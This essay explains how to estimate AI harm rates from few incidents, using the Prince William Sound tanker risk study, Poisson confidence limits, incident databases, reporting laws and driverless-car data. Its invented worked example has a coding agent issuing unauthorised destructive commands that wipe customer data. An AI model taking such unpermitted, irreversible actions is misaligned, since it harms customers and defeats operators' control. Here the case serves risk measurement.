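# Estimating harm rates from deployed AI when incidents are few: what maritime risk assessment offers

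## Why a few incidents cannot give a harm rate, and how shipping analysts responded

Companies that deploy AI systems need to estimate how often those systems will cause harm and how bad the harm will be, usually from only a handful of recorded incidents. When harm is common, an analyst can calculate its frequency from the historical record. *Prince William Sound Risk Assessment Overview* (Grabowski, 2005) explains that the frequency of rare harm has to be estimated with a model. Shipping analysts built such a model in the 1990s for oil tankers in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where there had been two relevant accidents. Their method is a close precedent for estimating harm rates from AI.

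A harm event is the bad outcome whose frequency the analyst wants to know. Exposure is the amount of use during which that outcome could happen, measured in tanker transits, miles, conversations or tasks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The harm rate is the expected number of harm events per unit of exposure, or per year. A deployment risk model estimates how often an AI system in use will cause a defined harm, and how severe that harm will be.

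The choice of unit affects how risky a system looks. A chatbot with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing harm in any conversation should cause about five harms a year if it has 50 million conversations annually. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about the EU's AI law, under which the same system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year. Measuring exposure also lets analysts distinguish a system that has become more dangerous from one that more people are using.

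### The arithmetic of small counts

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events over some stretch of exposure is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Suppose a system causes two harm events in a year. The best single estimate of the true rate is two a year, but many other rates could easily have produced the same count. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from the rate at which two or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives these limits as 0.24 and 7.22, so the true rate might be anywhere from about one event every four years to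 about seven a year.

That is a 30-fold range, and a longer record doesn't shrink it if the count stays at two. Converting a count into a rate divides the estimate and both limits by the exposure, so two events in twenty years give a lower rate with the same 30-fold range. The range narrows only with more events. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* gives an example with 14 events in 400 person-years, where the limits differ by a factor of three. Narrowing that to a factor of two takes about 30 events. A system that causes two a year would need fifteen years to reach 30, and no AI product stays the same for that long.

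Zero events are easier to misread. The chance of a clean year is e^(−μ), which drops to 5% when μ reaches 3.00, so a year without harm still allows a true rate of about three a year. (That limit puts the whole 5% on one side. The two-sided version gives 3.69, and the author of StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* admits to having grappled for years with which to use at zero. Either will do if the analyst says which.)

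More than 8,700 oil shipments had passed through Prince William Sound without serious incident when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989. EPA's *EVOS A Report to the President* (1989), written for President Bush two months later, said that this record had lulled the industry into complacency. Zero serious accidents in 8,700 shipments puts the upper limit on the accident rate at about one in 2,900 shipments. Tankers had been loading at Valdez since 1977, at roughly 750 shipments a year, so the record was compatible with a serious accident about every four years.

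The Poisson limits hold only if events are independent. When one bad software update destroys five customers' data in a week, that is closer to one event than five, so the true range is wider than the one in the table. Someone also has to choose which end of the range to plan around, and with limits 30-fold apart, that choice can determine the whole decision. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes using the upper limit to err toward caution or the lower one to keep regulatory burdens down.

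The operator also can't tell from small counts whether a safeguard works. Suppose the count falls from two events to one after a safeguard is added. The limits for one event are 0.03 and 5.57, which overlap almost completely with the limits for two, so the safeguard may have halved the rate or had no effect.

### The Prince William Sound study

The Exxon Valdez hit Bligh Reef in Alaska and spilled an estimated 11 million gallons of crude oil, which spread along more than 1,500 miles of shoreline and cost Exxon an estimated $2.2 billion to clean up. *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* (Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues, 2002) lists the safety measures that followed. Valdez Narrows and Hinchinbrook Entrance, two passages on the tankers' route, were now closed in high winds, and the Coast Guard made the Narrows one-way for tankers and other deep-draft ships. Tugs escorted every loaded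 tanker out, ready to help if its engine or steering failed, and a 1990 law required two tugs per tanker.

Everyone wanted to prevent another spill, but they disagreed about which of these measures worked and which further proposals were worth paying for. Earlier safety studies of the sound had not settled such questions because each side brought its own specialists, "pitting expert against expert", as Merrick and colleagues put it. In 1995 the five oil shipping companies formed a joint steering committee with Alaska's environmental agency, the US Coast Guard and a citizens' council whose members included local fishermen and environmentalists. The committee hired one team to work for all of them, drawn from George Washington University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Norwegian classification society Det Norske Veritas. The work cost roughly $2 million over two years.

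The team had almost no accidents to analyse. *Speaking the Truth in Maritime Risk Assessment*, a later paper on the uncertainty in these studies, reports fewer than three relevant accidents in both the Alaskan study and a sister study of the Washington State Ferries. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the US national academies, reviewed the Alaskan study in 1998 at the committee's request and counted "one grounding and one ice collision". It found ordinary statistics "extremely problematic" with so few accidents.

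Analysts with too few local accidents can add accidents from elsewhere, and a global database would have supplied enough groundings. The committee refused on the grounds that worldwide figures might not represent the sound, and Merrick and colleagues write that it allowed only local data. The National Research Council, however, found that worldwide data had been used to fill gaps, for example on fires and sinkings. Both accounts may be right, since the contractors ran several models side by side. Adding accidents from elsewhere raises the count, but they come from ships, crews and waters that may be nothing like the ones being assessed.

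### Splitting the accident into parts

Instead of estimating the accident rate in a single step, the team broke each accident into a sequence of events. A tanker starts in a situation defined by its location, nearby traffic, wind, visibility, ice and escorts. Then something goes wrong, such as a propulsion failure or a bad decision on the bridge. The team called this the triggering incident, the immediate precursor of an accident. Most triggering incidents end harmlessly because the crew recovers or a tug takes hold of the ship, but a few end in a collision or a grounding.

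Each step gets its own probability, and the formula adds up every route to an accident:

P(accident) = Σ over situations j, Σ over incidents i, of P(situation j) × P(incident i | situation j) × P(accident | incident i, situation j)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies how often a situation comes up by how often a particular thing goes wrong in it and by how often that ends in an accident, then sums over all the combinations. The result is a probability per time period, and multiplying it by the number of periods in a year gives the expected accidents per year.

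The ferry study described each situation by ten factors, including the route, the class of ferry and the type of vessel nearby. Even before wind speed is included, these factors give more than 400,000 combinations. Many of those could never occur, but there are still too many to observe an accident rate for each one.

The split helps because each part can draw on a different source, and most of these sources hold more data than the accident record. The team estimated how often situations arise by feeding Coast Guard traffic records and weather data into a simulation that counted the combinations. The shipping companies' own logs supplied data on mechanical failures that could trigger an accident, but the team had almost no reliable data on human error. They also had little data on how often incidents lead to accidents. To fill these gaps, the team asked mariners to compare pairs of ships,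 or pairs of situations, and judge which was riskier. They did not ask for accident rates directly. *Using system simulation to model the impact of human error in a maritime system* (Harrald, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 1998) states that experts can explain how risky well-described situations are but "cannot estimate the frequency of occurrence of rare events". Comparisons give only relative risks, so the team then scaled them to the few observed counts, a step known here as anchoring.

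Splitting an accident into stages also shows which stage each safety measure affects. In Harrald and colleagues' classification, better safety management makes errors rarer, closing a passage in high wind removes a dangerous situation, and an escort tug lowers the chance that an engine failure leads to a grounding, without making the failure itself less likely. Merrick and colleagues reran the model without the post-1989 safety measures and estimated that those measures had cut accident frequency by 75%. Comparing raw accident counts could not have produced that figure. But it is a model output, and the National Research Council judged that the study's relative rankings were probably more meaningful than its numbers.

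### An invented coding agent

The same scheme fits an AI system, and a made-up example shows how. Every number in it is invented.

A company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its customers' machines. In its first year the agent carries out 1 million tasks, and the harm event, unrecoverable loss of customer data, occurs twice. The triggering incident is an unauthorised destructive command, meaning one that deletes or overwrites something the agent had no permission to touch. Three yes-or-no circumstances define eight possible situations: whether the agent has access to production (the live systems that hold real customer data), whether a human must approve destructive commands before they run, and whether a tested backup exists.

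| Term | Prince William Sound | Invented coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Tanker traffic over a year | 1 million tasks a year |
| Situation | Location, traffic, wind, visibility, ice, escorts | Production access, human approval, tested backup |
| Triggering incident | Engine or steering failure, human error | Unauthorised destructive command |
| Near miss | Engine fails, tug holds the tanker | Agent deletes data, backup restores it |
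| Harm event | Collision, grounding or other tanker accident | Unrecoverable loss of customer data |

Counting harm events alone gives the company a rate of two per million tasks, with limits of 0.24 and 7.22. Now take the worst situation: production access, no human approval and no tested backup. Suppose 20,000 of the million tasks (2%) happen under those conditions, that the agent issues an unauthorised destructive command in one of every 2,000 of them, and that one such command in ten ends in permanent loss. Then

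1,000,000 × 0.02 × 1/2,000 × 1/10 = 1 harm event a year

from this situation. The other seven add their own products, and the sum is the harm rate.

The company could know some of these numbers more precisely than others. The 20,000 tasks come from usage logs, with little error if the logs are good. The ten destructive commands are also a small count, but the Poisson limits for ten are 4.80 and 18.39, which differ by a factor of about four instead of 30. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty is in the one-in-ten chance that a command causes a permanent loss, so the company should focus on improving that estimate.

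Splitting a harm rate into parts doesn't add information by itself, and a poor split can make the estimate less certain. Suppose the analyst knows each of the three numbers only to within a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the product is known to within a factor of about seven either way, which is a 45-fold range. Counting the two harm events gave a 30-fold range. If each number is known to within a factor of two, the range narrows to about 11-fold. Splitting helps when at least some of the parts are much better known than the overall rate.

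The analogy with ships is also loose in an important way, because an AI agent that deletes the wrong database is more like an officer who misreads a chart than an engine that fails. Engine failures are mechanical events with maintenance records, but human error was the part of the Alaskan study that had the sparsest data and in which the National Research Council had the least confidence. The agent's operator has one advantage over the shipping companies, since software can record every command.

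### Chance variation and parameter uncertainty

Even if the company knew that the agent's true rate was two losses a year, it couldn't predict next year's count. At that rate, about one year in seven has no losses, and about one in seven has four or more. This variation is due to chance, and further study can't remove it. A manager who credits a new safeguard for a year without losses may be seeing only chance variation.

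The other problem is parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the true rate. The limits of 0.24 and 7.22 describe this uncertainty. If the true rate is 0.24, the chance of no losses next year is 79%, but if it is 7.22, the chance is below 0.1%. More data and better analysis do reduce this kind of uncertainty. *Speaking the Truth in Maritime Risk Assessment* draws the same contrast, between being unsure whether an accident will happen and being unsure how probable it is.

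Not all statisticians accept that the distinction between chance variation and ignorance is fundamental. The same paper cites Winkler's objection that chance variation is also ignorance of which event will happen. The paper keeps the distinction because it helps in explaining results to decision-makers and in deciding where more data would be worth the money. Those practical reasons seem sufficient for an AI operator. The paper leaves aside a further kind of doubt, about whether the model has the right form.

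The Alaskan study reported single numbers without ranges. Its team had proposed an uncertainty analysis but lacked the time and budget for it, and the National Research Council made the omission one of its main criticisms. It would be a mistake for AI developers to copy this omission. A model with 400,000 combinations looks precise, and a reader cannot tell from a single figure that much of the model rests on two accidents and questionnaires.

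### Who builds such models for AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), says that AI risk modelling "is still in its infancy". Most of the team work at SaferAI, a group that develops quantitative risk methods. They warn that developers' published estimates mostly measure what a model is capable of, which is an input to a risk model and not a result. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on what that is.

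Most of this work is about catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues cover only the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, plus some loss-of-control scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's method, which combines scenarios with expert estimates. Its worked application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), is about criminals using AI. None of this work covers accidents such as a coding agent wiping a customer's database.

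There is less work on ordinary deployment harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of that harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies the same split to one configured system, with its tools, permissions and safeguards, and insists that each factor needs its own evidence. This split is very close to the maritime formula without its sum over situations. Without that sum, a single average failure rate would hide the fact that the invented agent above is dangerous mostly in 2% of its tasks. Srivastava also says that the framework has not yet been empirically validated.

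Insurers have the most direct commercial reason to want harm rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to price insurance for AI agents as severity times probability times usage. It would use simulated deployments in place of the actuarial tables the industry lacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sets its loss sizes by scenario because systematic claim histories for agents "do not yet exist".

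AI researchers have made more progress on estimating how often a model misbehaves. A model can pass a small test and still produce dangerous answers over billions of requests, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such behaviours at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries a harmful output appears only after 10,000 samples or more, and its method estimates such probabilities with 5% of the samples that plain repeated sampling would need. In the maritime formula, these are estimates of P(incident | situation). Calculating a harm rate also requires estimates of how often the situation comes up in real use and how often the bad output hurts someone.

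## Defining the harm, measuring use and reading the incident record

Before splitting a harm rate into parts, an analyst needs a definition of which events count as the harm and a measure of use to divide them by. Either choice can change the rate several-fold. The analyst then needs a record of incidents, and the public records of AI incidents in 2026 are poorly suited to estimating a rate.

### What counts as a harm event

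Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear power or aerospace system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that they can't do this for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. That is a reason to model one named harm at a time, and to define it precisely enough that two people reading the same case would count it the same way.

For the hypothetical coding agent, the harm event is unrecoverable loss of customer data, but some cases are still ambiguous. A customer might rebuild the lost records by hand over three weeks, or might want back a table that they had told the agent to delete. The company could count a loss only if the data is still missing after 30 days and the customer did not approve the deletion. It could also count a faulty update as one event and record the number of customers affected under severity. Other rules could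 work too, but the company should write its rules down before anyone looks at the cases, because the people deciding the borderline ones may prefer a higher or lower total.

Raising the severity threshold can by itself remove most of the incidents from a count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, reviewed the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, the researchers counted 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to log even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot.

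The AI may be only one of several causes of a harm. Suppose the coding agent runs a buggy script that a human wrote, and the customer's backup stopped working months ago. The agent, the programmer and the failed backup all contributed to the harm. The company can count only the cases where investigators blame the agent, or it can count every case involving the agent and compare the total with that for similar work done without it. The driverless taxi company Waymo takes the second approach, counting injury crashes regardless of fault for both its own cars and human drivers.

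Counting involvement avoids arguments about blame, but it requires a comparison group, and nobody has one for most AI harms. Someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice and gets sicker might have got sicker anyway. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to follow similar patients who never asked a chatbot. Without such a group, it is probably best to sort cases into clear and doubtful ones and calculate the rate with and without the doubtful ones.

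### Choosing the unit of exposure

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats exposure as part of the question an analyst is asking, rather than as a correction to make afterwards. To see why, consider a larger invented record for the coding agent, with 10 million tasks and still two losses of customer data. The company then releases a new version that takes on longer jobs.

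| Invented figures | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 2 million |
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 2 million |
| Losses of customer data | 2 | 4 |
| Losses per million tasks | 0.2 | 2 |
| Losses per million agent-hours | 2 | 2 |

The new version looks ten times as dangerous per task but no more dangerous per hour of work, though with counts this small, chance could account for much of either result. A customer deciding whether to hand over a job wants the rate per task. An engineer asking whether the new version is more prone to mistakes would do better with the rate per hour, or per command that could delete or overwrite something, since a task that only reads files can't destroy data.

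If a million new users sign up and only ask the agent to explain code, losses per task will fall although the agent is no safer. Dividing losses by the number of commands that could delete something avoids this problem, but it hides any change in how often the agent issues those commands. If the new version issued twice as many per task, customers would lose twice as much data while the rate per command stayed flat. Logging both tasks and these commands takes little effort and lets an operator see either change.

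Conversations are a natural unit of use when a single chatbot answer could cause the harm. They are a poor unit when harm builds up in a person over months, as dependence on a companion chatbot might, because a thousand conversations with the same user aren't a thousand separate chances of harm. Users are a better unit in that case, though an average over users mixes people who log in monthly with people who use the chatbot all day.

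Whatever unit is used to measure use, a harm rate applies to the conditions in which that use took place. Lin and colleagues make this point about driverless cars, whose records come from particular cities, roads and weather. Similarly, a record of ten million tasks on small firms' test servers would be little help in estimating the harm rate on a hospital's live database.

### What the public incident databases hold

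The best-known public source is the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection drawn mostly from press coverage. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also works from news stories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk but adds no new incidents.

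These sources count incidents but not exposure. When the count rises, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or journalists may be paying more attention. Abraham and colleagues, a team that includes the AI Incident Database's founder, say that counts alone can't separate these explanations.

They tested how well the database tracks actual incidents involving driverless cars, the one field with a better record. California requires every company testing driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its mileage each year. The team compared the database's monthly count of driverless-car incidents with the state's count of collisions from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means the two counts were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months, to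 allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.20. The team also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Some of that mismatch was to be expected, because the database includes Tesla crashes with a human supervising and a few incidents outside California, while the state's record includes bumps too minor for any newspaper. Still, the press count was almost useless for estimating the collision count, even though reporters watch this industry closely. Press coverage is likely to be a worse guide to incidents such as a coding agent deleting a small company's files.

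Where no one measures use, researchers look for a substitute. Abraham and colleagues used the GitHub stars on eight deepfake tools. Stars are bookmarks that programmers give to software projects, and a programmer who stars a tool may have made no deepfakes or thousands. The team accepts that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk.

Turning press reports into probabilities doesn't solve this either. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) builds a model from incident news that can calculate how often a kind of AI system appears together with a particular hazard. If 30% of news reports about hiring software mentioned discrimination (an invented figure), such a model would give a probability of 30%, but that is a share of news reports. The share of job applicants whom the software treats unfairly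 could be far lower or far higher, because reporters don't write about ordinary applications.

Incident records are useful even without exposure data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison does not require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports, but it cannot be used to estimate crash rates. The operator of a coding agent can similarly use public cases to find out which situations recur and belong in the risk model.

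### What reporting laws add

Mandatory reports should be more complete than press coverage. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone died. This duty applies only if the provider finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so incidents whose cause remains unclear may never be recorded.

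Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers little yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. A general coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes a separate reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models. The template covers serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days and might include a wiped database.

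Since January 2026, California law has required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists what qualifies, including harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Losing a customer's database is far too minor to qualify.

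Outside analysts will see little of what California collects. Developers file through a confidential portal, which the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain the filings through records requests and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

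New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and a new state office will publish an annual report, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The insurance publisher IRMI lists what an incident report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list does not include how much the model was used.

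So these laws should produce better counts of very severe events, but they still won't provide exposure data. The California and New York laws would not have captured either of the invented agent's data losses. For harm of that size, the operator's own logs are the main source of data.

### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Waymo voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. In September 2026 it reported more than 270 million such miles through June, across five metropolitan areas, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It put the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

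Most of the work goes into estimating the second number, the human benchmark. The method is described on Waymo's safety data page, which covers 220.6 million miles driven through March 2026. Waymo's analysts take police-reported crashes and total miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis run, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. The resulting benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.03 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been close to useless.

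The analysts also correct for unreported crashes. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they raise the human rate from about 2.66 to 3.91 per million miles, against Waymo's 0.71. This increases Waymo's advantage from about 73% to 82%. The correction seems reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities and that it can't easily put a range on the estimate. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably understates its cars' advantage.

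Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in those places, including people who are drunk or half asleep. That suits its aim of measuring how its cars change the present level of harm. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver would need a different comparison, and Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers would allow it. Waymo also doesn't match the time of day, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night.

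*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for two groups of human-driven cars. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than for the newest ones, which have modern safety features, so better cars explain little of the gap.

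In an outside check, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. But the IIHS researchers also had to get the mileage from Waymo. They identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't available.

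Even over 220 million miles, Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 50. The Poisson limits for three events are 0.62 and 8.77, a 14-fold range, so Waymo's own rate of serious crashes remains quite uncertain. Yet even the upper limit is 82% below 50. A few events can therefore show that a system is much safer than a well-measured alternative, even when they are too few to estimate the system's own rate precisely. The coding agent's operator would benefit from the same kind of comparison, but would first need to know how often human engineers destroy customer data per million tasks, and there seems to be no public figure for this.

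### Why safer operators can look worse

The Prince William Sound team found that better-managed oil shippers reported more equipment failures than worse-managed ones. The team assumed that the better-managed companies recorded more of their failures, not that they had more of them. It therefore calculated failure rates only from the companies with the best management scores, whose reporting systems it considered the most mature.

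The National Research Council's *Data Collection and Use*, a chapter of its 1998 review, "questions the wisdom of this approach". The scores came from audits at company headquarters, followed by visits to one or two ships per company. The reviewers doubted that this was enough to show whether crews followed the written procedures. The team had also used the scores to convert relative results into absolute ones, assuming that a company's failures fall in proportion as its audit score rises. The reviewers called that assumption unsupported. They couldn't check it because the team had agreed with the shippers to destroy the combined database when the study ended.

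The team was probably right about why the safer companies reported more, but its remedy is harder to defend. Companies that keep good records report their own failures more fully. But if they also maintain their ships better, their failure rate will understate the rate at other companies, and the team's adjustment for those companies was based on the audit scores.

AI operators face the same problem. If one company's agent issues 100 unauthorised destructive commands and its monitoring catches 90, while a competitor's agent issues 200 and the competitor catches 60, the first company's record looks 50% worse even though its agent issued half as many. A regulator or insurer who ranks companies by reported incidents will penalise those that monitor most thoroughly. A lack of reports is not evidence of safety either. In the Alaskan study, 43 of the 55 operators surveyed never returned the questionnaire.

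### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

An operator with two separate sources of incident reports can estimate how many incidents both have missed. Over the invented agent's 10 million tasks, an automated monitor finds 400 triggering incidents (unauthorised destructive commands) and users report 100. Forty appear in both lists, so the company knows of 460 distinct incidents.

The monitor caught 40 of the 100 incidents that users reported. If it catches the same 40% of all incidents, its 400 finds are 40% of the total, and the total is 1,000:

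total ≈ (monitor's count × users' count) / overlap = (400 × 100) / 40 = 1,000

So about 540 incidents were missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that an incident users report is no more likely than any other to trip the monitor. In practice both sources will tend to catch the obvious cases. Suppose the true total is still 1,000, made up as follows:

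| Invented figures | Actual | Monitor finds | Users report | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious incidents | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Subtle incidents | 600 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 80 |

The overlap is now 80, and the formula gives 500, half the true number. Worse, the wrong estimate looks more precise. Allowing for sampling error, its 95% range is roughly 460 to 540, compared with roughly 770 to 1,200 for the estimate of 1,000. Doing the calculation separately for obvious and subtle incidents recovers the 400 obvious ones but not the 600 subtle ones, because users reported none of those and so there is no overlap.

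Errors can also push the estimate up. If the company fails to notice that ten of the user reports match incidents the monitor found, the overlap in the first example drops from 40 to 30 and the estimate rises to 1,333. False alarms from the monitor also raise the estimate.

A random audit is a better second source than user reports, because reviewers look at tasks selected by chance. If there are 1,000 incidents in 10 million tasks, a random sample of 100,000 tasks should contain about ten. The limits for ten events put the total between 480 and 1,840, so 500 is still possible. Auditing 400,000 tasks and finding 40 incidents would narrow the range to about 710 to 1,360 and rule out 500. Reviewers could skip every task in which the agent ran no command that could delete or overwrite anything, which should make an audit of that size affordable.

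The model's estimated loss rate depends on which total of triggering incidents is used. Two recorded data losses give a rate of one per 500 incidents if the total is 1,000, and one per 250 if it is 500. Two may also be an undercount, since a customer might not look for a deleted archive until the annual accounts are due. The overlap method is no help with so few losses, but the company can ask customers whose systems had a known triggering incident to check whether anything is missing.

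## Simulating use to count risky situations

The company needs to know where the invented coding agent issued its roughly 1,000 unauthorised destructive commands, because the total alone is of limited use. A command that harmlessly wipes a scratch copy of a database may permanently destroy data on a live system. The company therefore needs to know how often each situation comes up. The Prince William Sound team needed the same information about tankers, but nobody had recorded it.

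### Why separate records were not enough

The Coast Guard logged ship movements, and buoys recorded the wind, but nobody had recorded how often a loaded tanker met a fishing fleet in high wind. If traffic and weather had been independent, the team could have multiplied their frequencies. For example, if a tanker were in a passage 10% of the time and winds there were dangerous 10% of the time (both invented figures), the two would coincide 1% of the time.

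Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues (2000), in *A Systems Approach to Managing Oil Transportation Risk in Prince William Sound*, explain why risky situations can't be counted from separate averages for traffic and weather. The Coast Guard closes Valdez Narrows in high winds, so tankers almost never pass through in those conditions. After a long closure, the waiting tankers cause congestion, which makes encounters more common than average traffic would suggest. The one-way rule in the Narrows also brings ships together at either end, and the number of escort tugs depends on the wind and the size of the tanker. The team defined each situation by 23 factors, and because many of these depend on each other, they decided to simulate the whole system.

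### How the simulation worked

The team took ship movements from the Coast Guard's logs and programmed 125 routes from its traffic plots. For other vessels, it used ferry timetables and a survey of the fishing industry. The program generated arrivals at random for most types of traffic, spaced according to the pattern in the records. The team simulated wind, visibility and ice with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each kind of weather depends only on the previous weather. It then added the rules on closures, one-way traffic, escorts, docks and anchorages.

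Every five minutes of simulated time, the program updated the traffic and the weather. It recorded each tanker's situation and added an entry for every vessel close enough to interact with the tanker. The team ran the simulation for 25 simulated years, or about 2.6 million snapshots, and averaged the counts to get a yearly frequency for each situation. Merrick and colleagues call this using the simulation as an "event counter".

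Counting encounters requires a rule for what counts as one. *A Traffic Density Analysis of Proposed Ferry Service Expansion*, by Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues, defines one for ferries in San Francisco Bay. Any vessel within half a nautical mile of a ferry counts. A vessel farther away counts only if it will cross the ferry's track within five minutes, at most one nautical mile ahead or half a mile behind. Ferry captains, who care more about which vessel will arrive first than about which is closest, helped develop the rule.

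For San Francisco, the team used recorded traffic in the simulation instead of generating random arrivals, so it didn't have to check whether those arrivals were realistic. The recordings left out yachts, which are sometimes the most numerous vessels on the bay, so the team added 828 scheduled regattas. Nobody had recorded visibility either, so the team predicted fog from the dew point and the water temperature, and asked pilots and traffic controllers how foggy each season was compared with late summer.

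In Alaska, Coast Guard traffic controllers checked the simulation by watching it on a display like their own and by comparing totals, such as trips to the anchorage, with their records. Members of the steering committee also found traffic rules that the team had programmed wrongly. These checks covered only the traffic, and the team still had to assign an accident probability to each situation.

### What the team found in Alaska

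Merrick and colleagues estimated that about 60% of expected accidents were collisions in the port, Valdez Narrows and the neighbouring Valdez Arm, mainly with the fishing boats that crowd those waters when the state opens fishing. Few of these boats are large enough to pierce a tanker's hull, so the collisions added little to the expected oil spill. They estimated that groundings in the Narrows or Hinchinbrook Entrance, which people around the sound commonly believed before the study to be the most likely accident, made up only about 15%.

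Merrick and colleagues found that escort tugs accounted for more of the oil expected to spill in collisions than any other type of vessel. The tugs accompany loaded tankers out, then pass other outbound tankers on the way back to port, and they can hit a tanker hard enough to spill its cargo. Even so, total expected outflow in the model was 43% lower with escorts than without them. Cutting the number of tugs per tanker reduced collisions but allowed more groundings, and total outflow rose by 8%. The team then tried two tugs close to shore and one in the central sound, with others on standby. This kept the protection against groundings and reduced collisions, and the operators adopted it.

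The weather closures had a similar side effect. The existing closures lowered risk in the two passages they covered but raised it in Valdez Arm and the central sound, for a small overall benefit. Total risk went up when the team simulated closing the passages at lower wind speeds. Risk rose everywhere except the Narrows, so an analyst who looked only there would have recommended the stricter rule.

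### The reviewers' objections

The National Research Council objected that the traffic data came only from 1995, an unusual year. The Coast Guard, the state's fisheries department and the fishing industry had coordinated poorly, so many fishing boats worked near tankers. They fixed the problem in 1996, so the finding about fishing boats may have been right about 1995 but out of date when the team reported it. Running the simulation for 25 years doesn't help, because every simulated year is based on the 1995 data.

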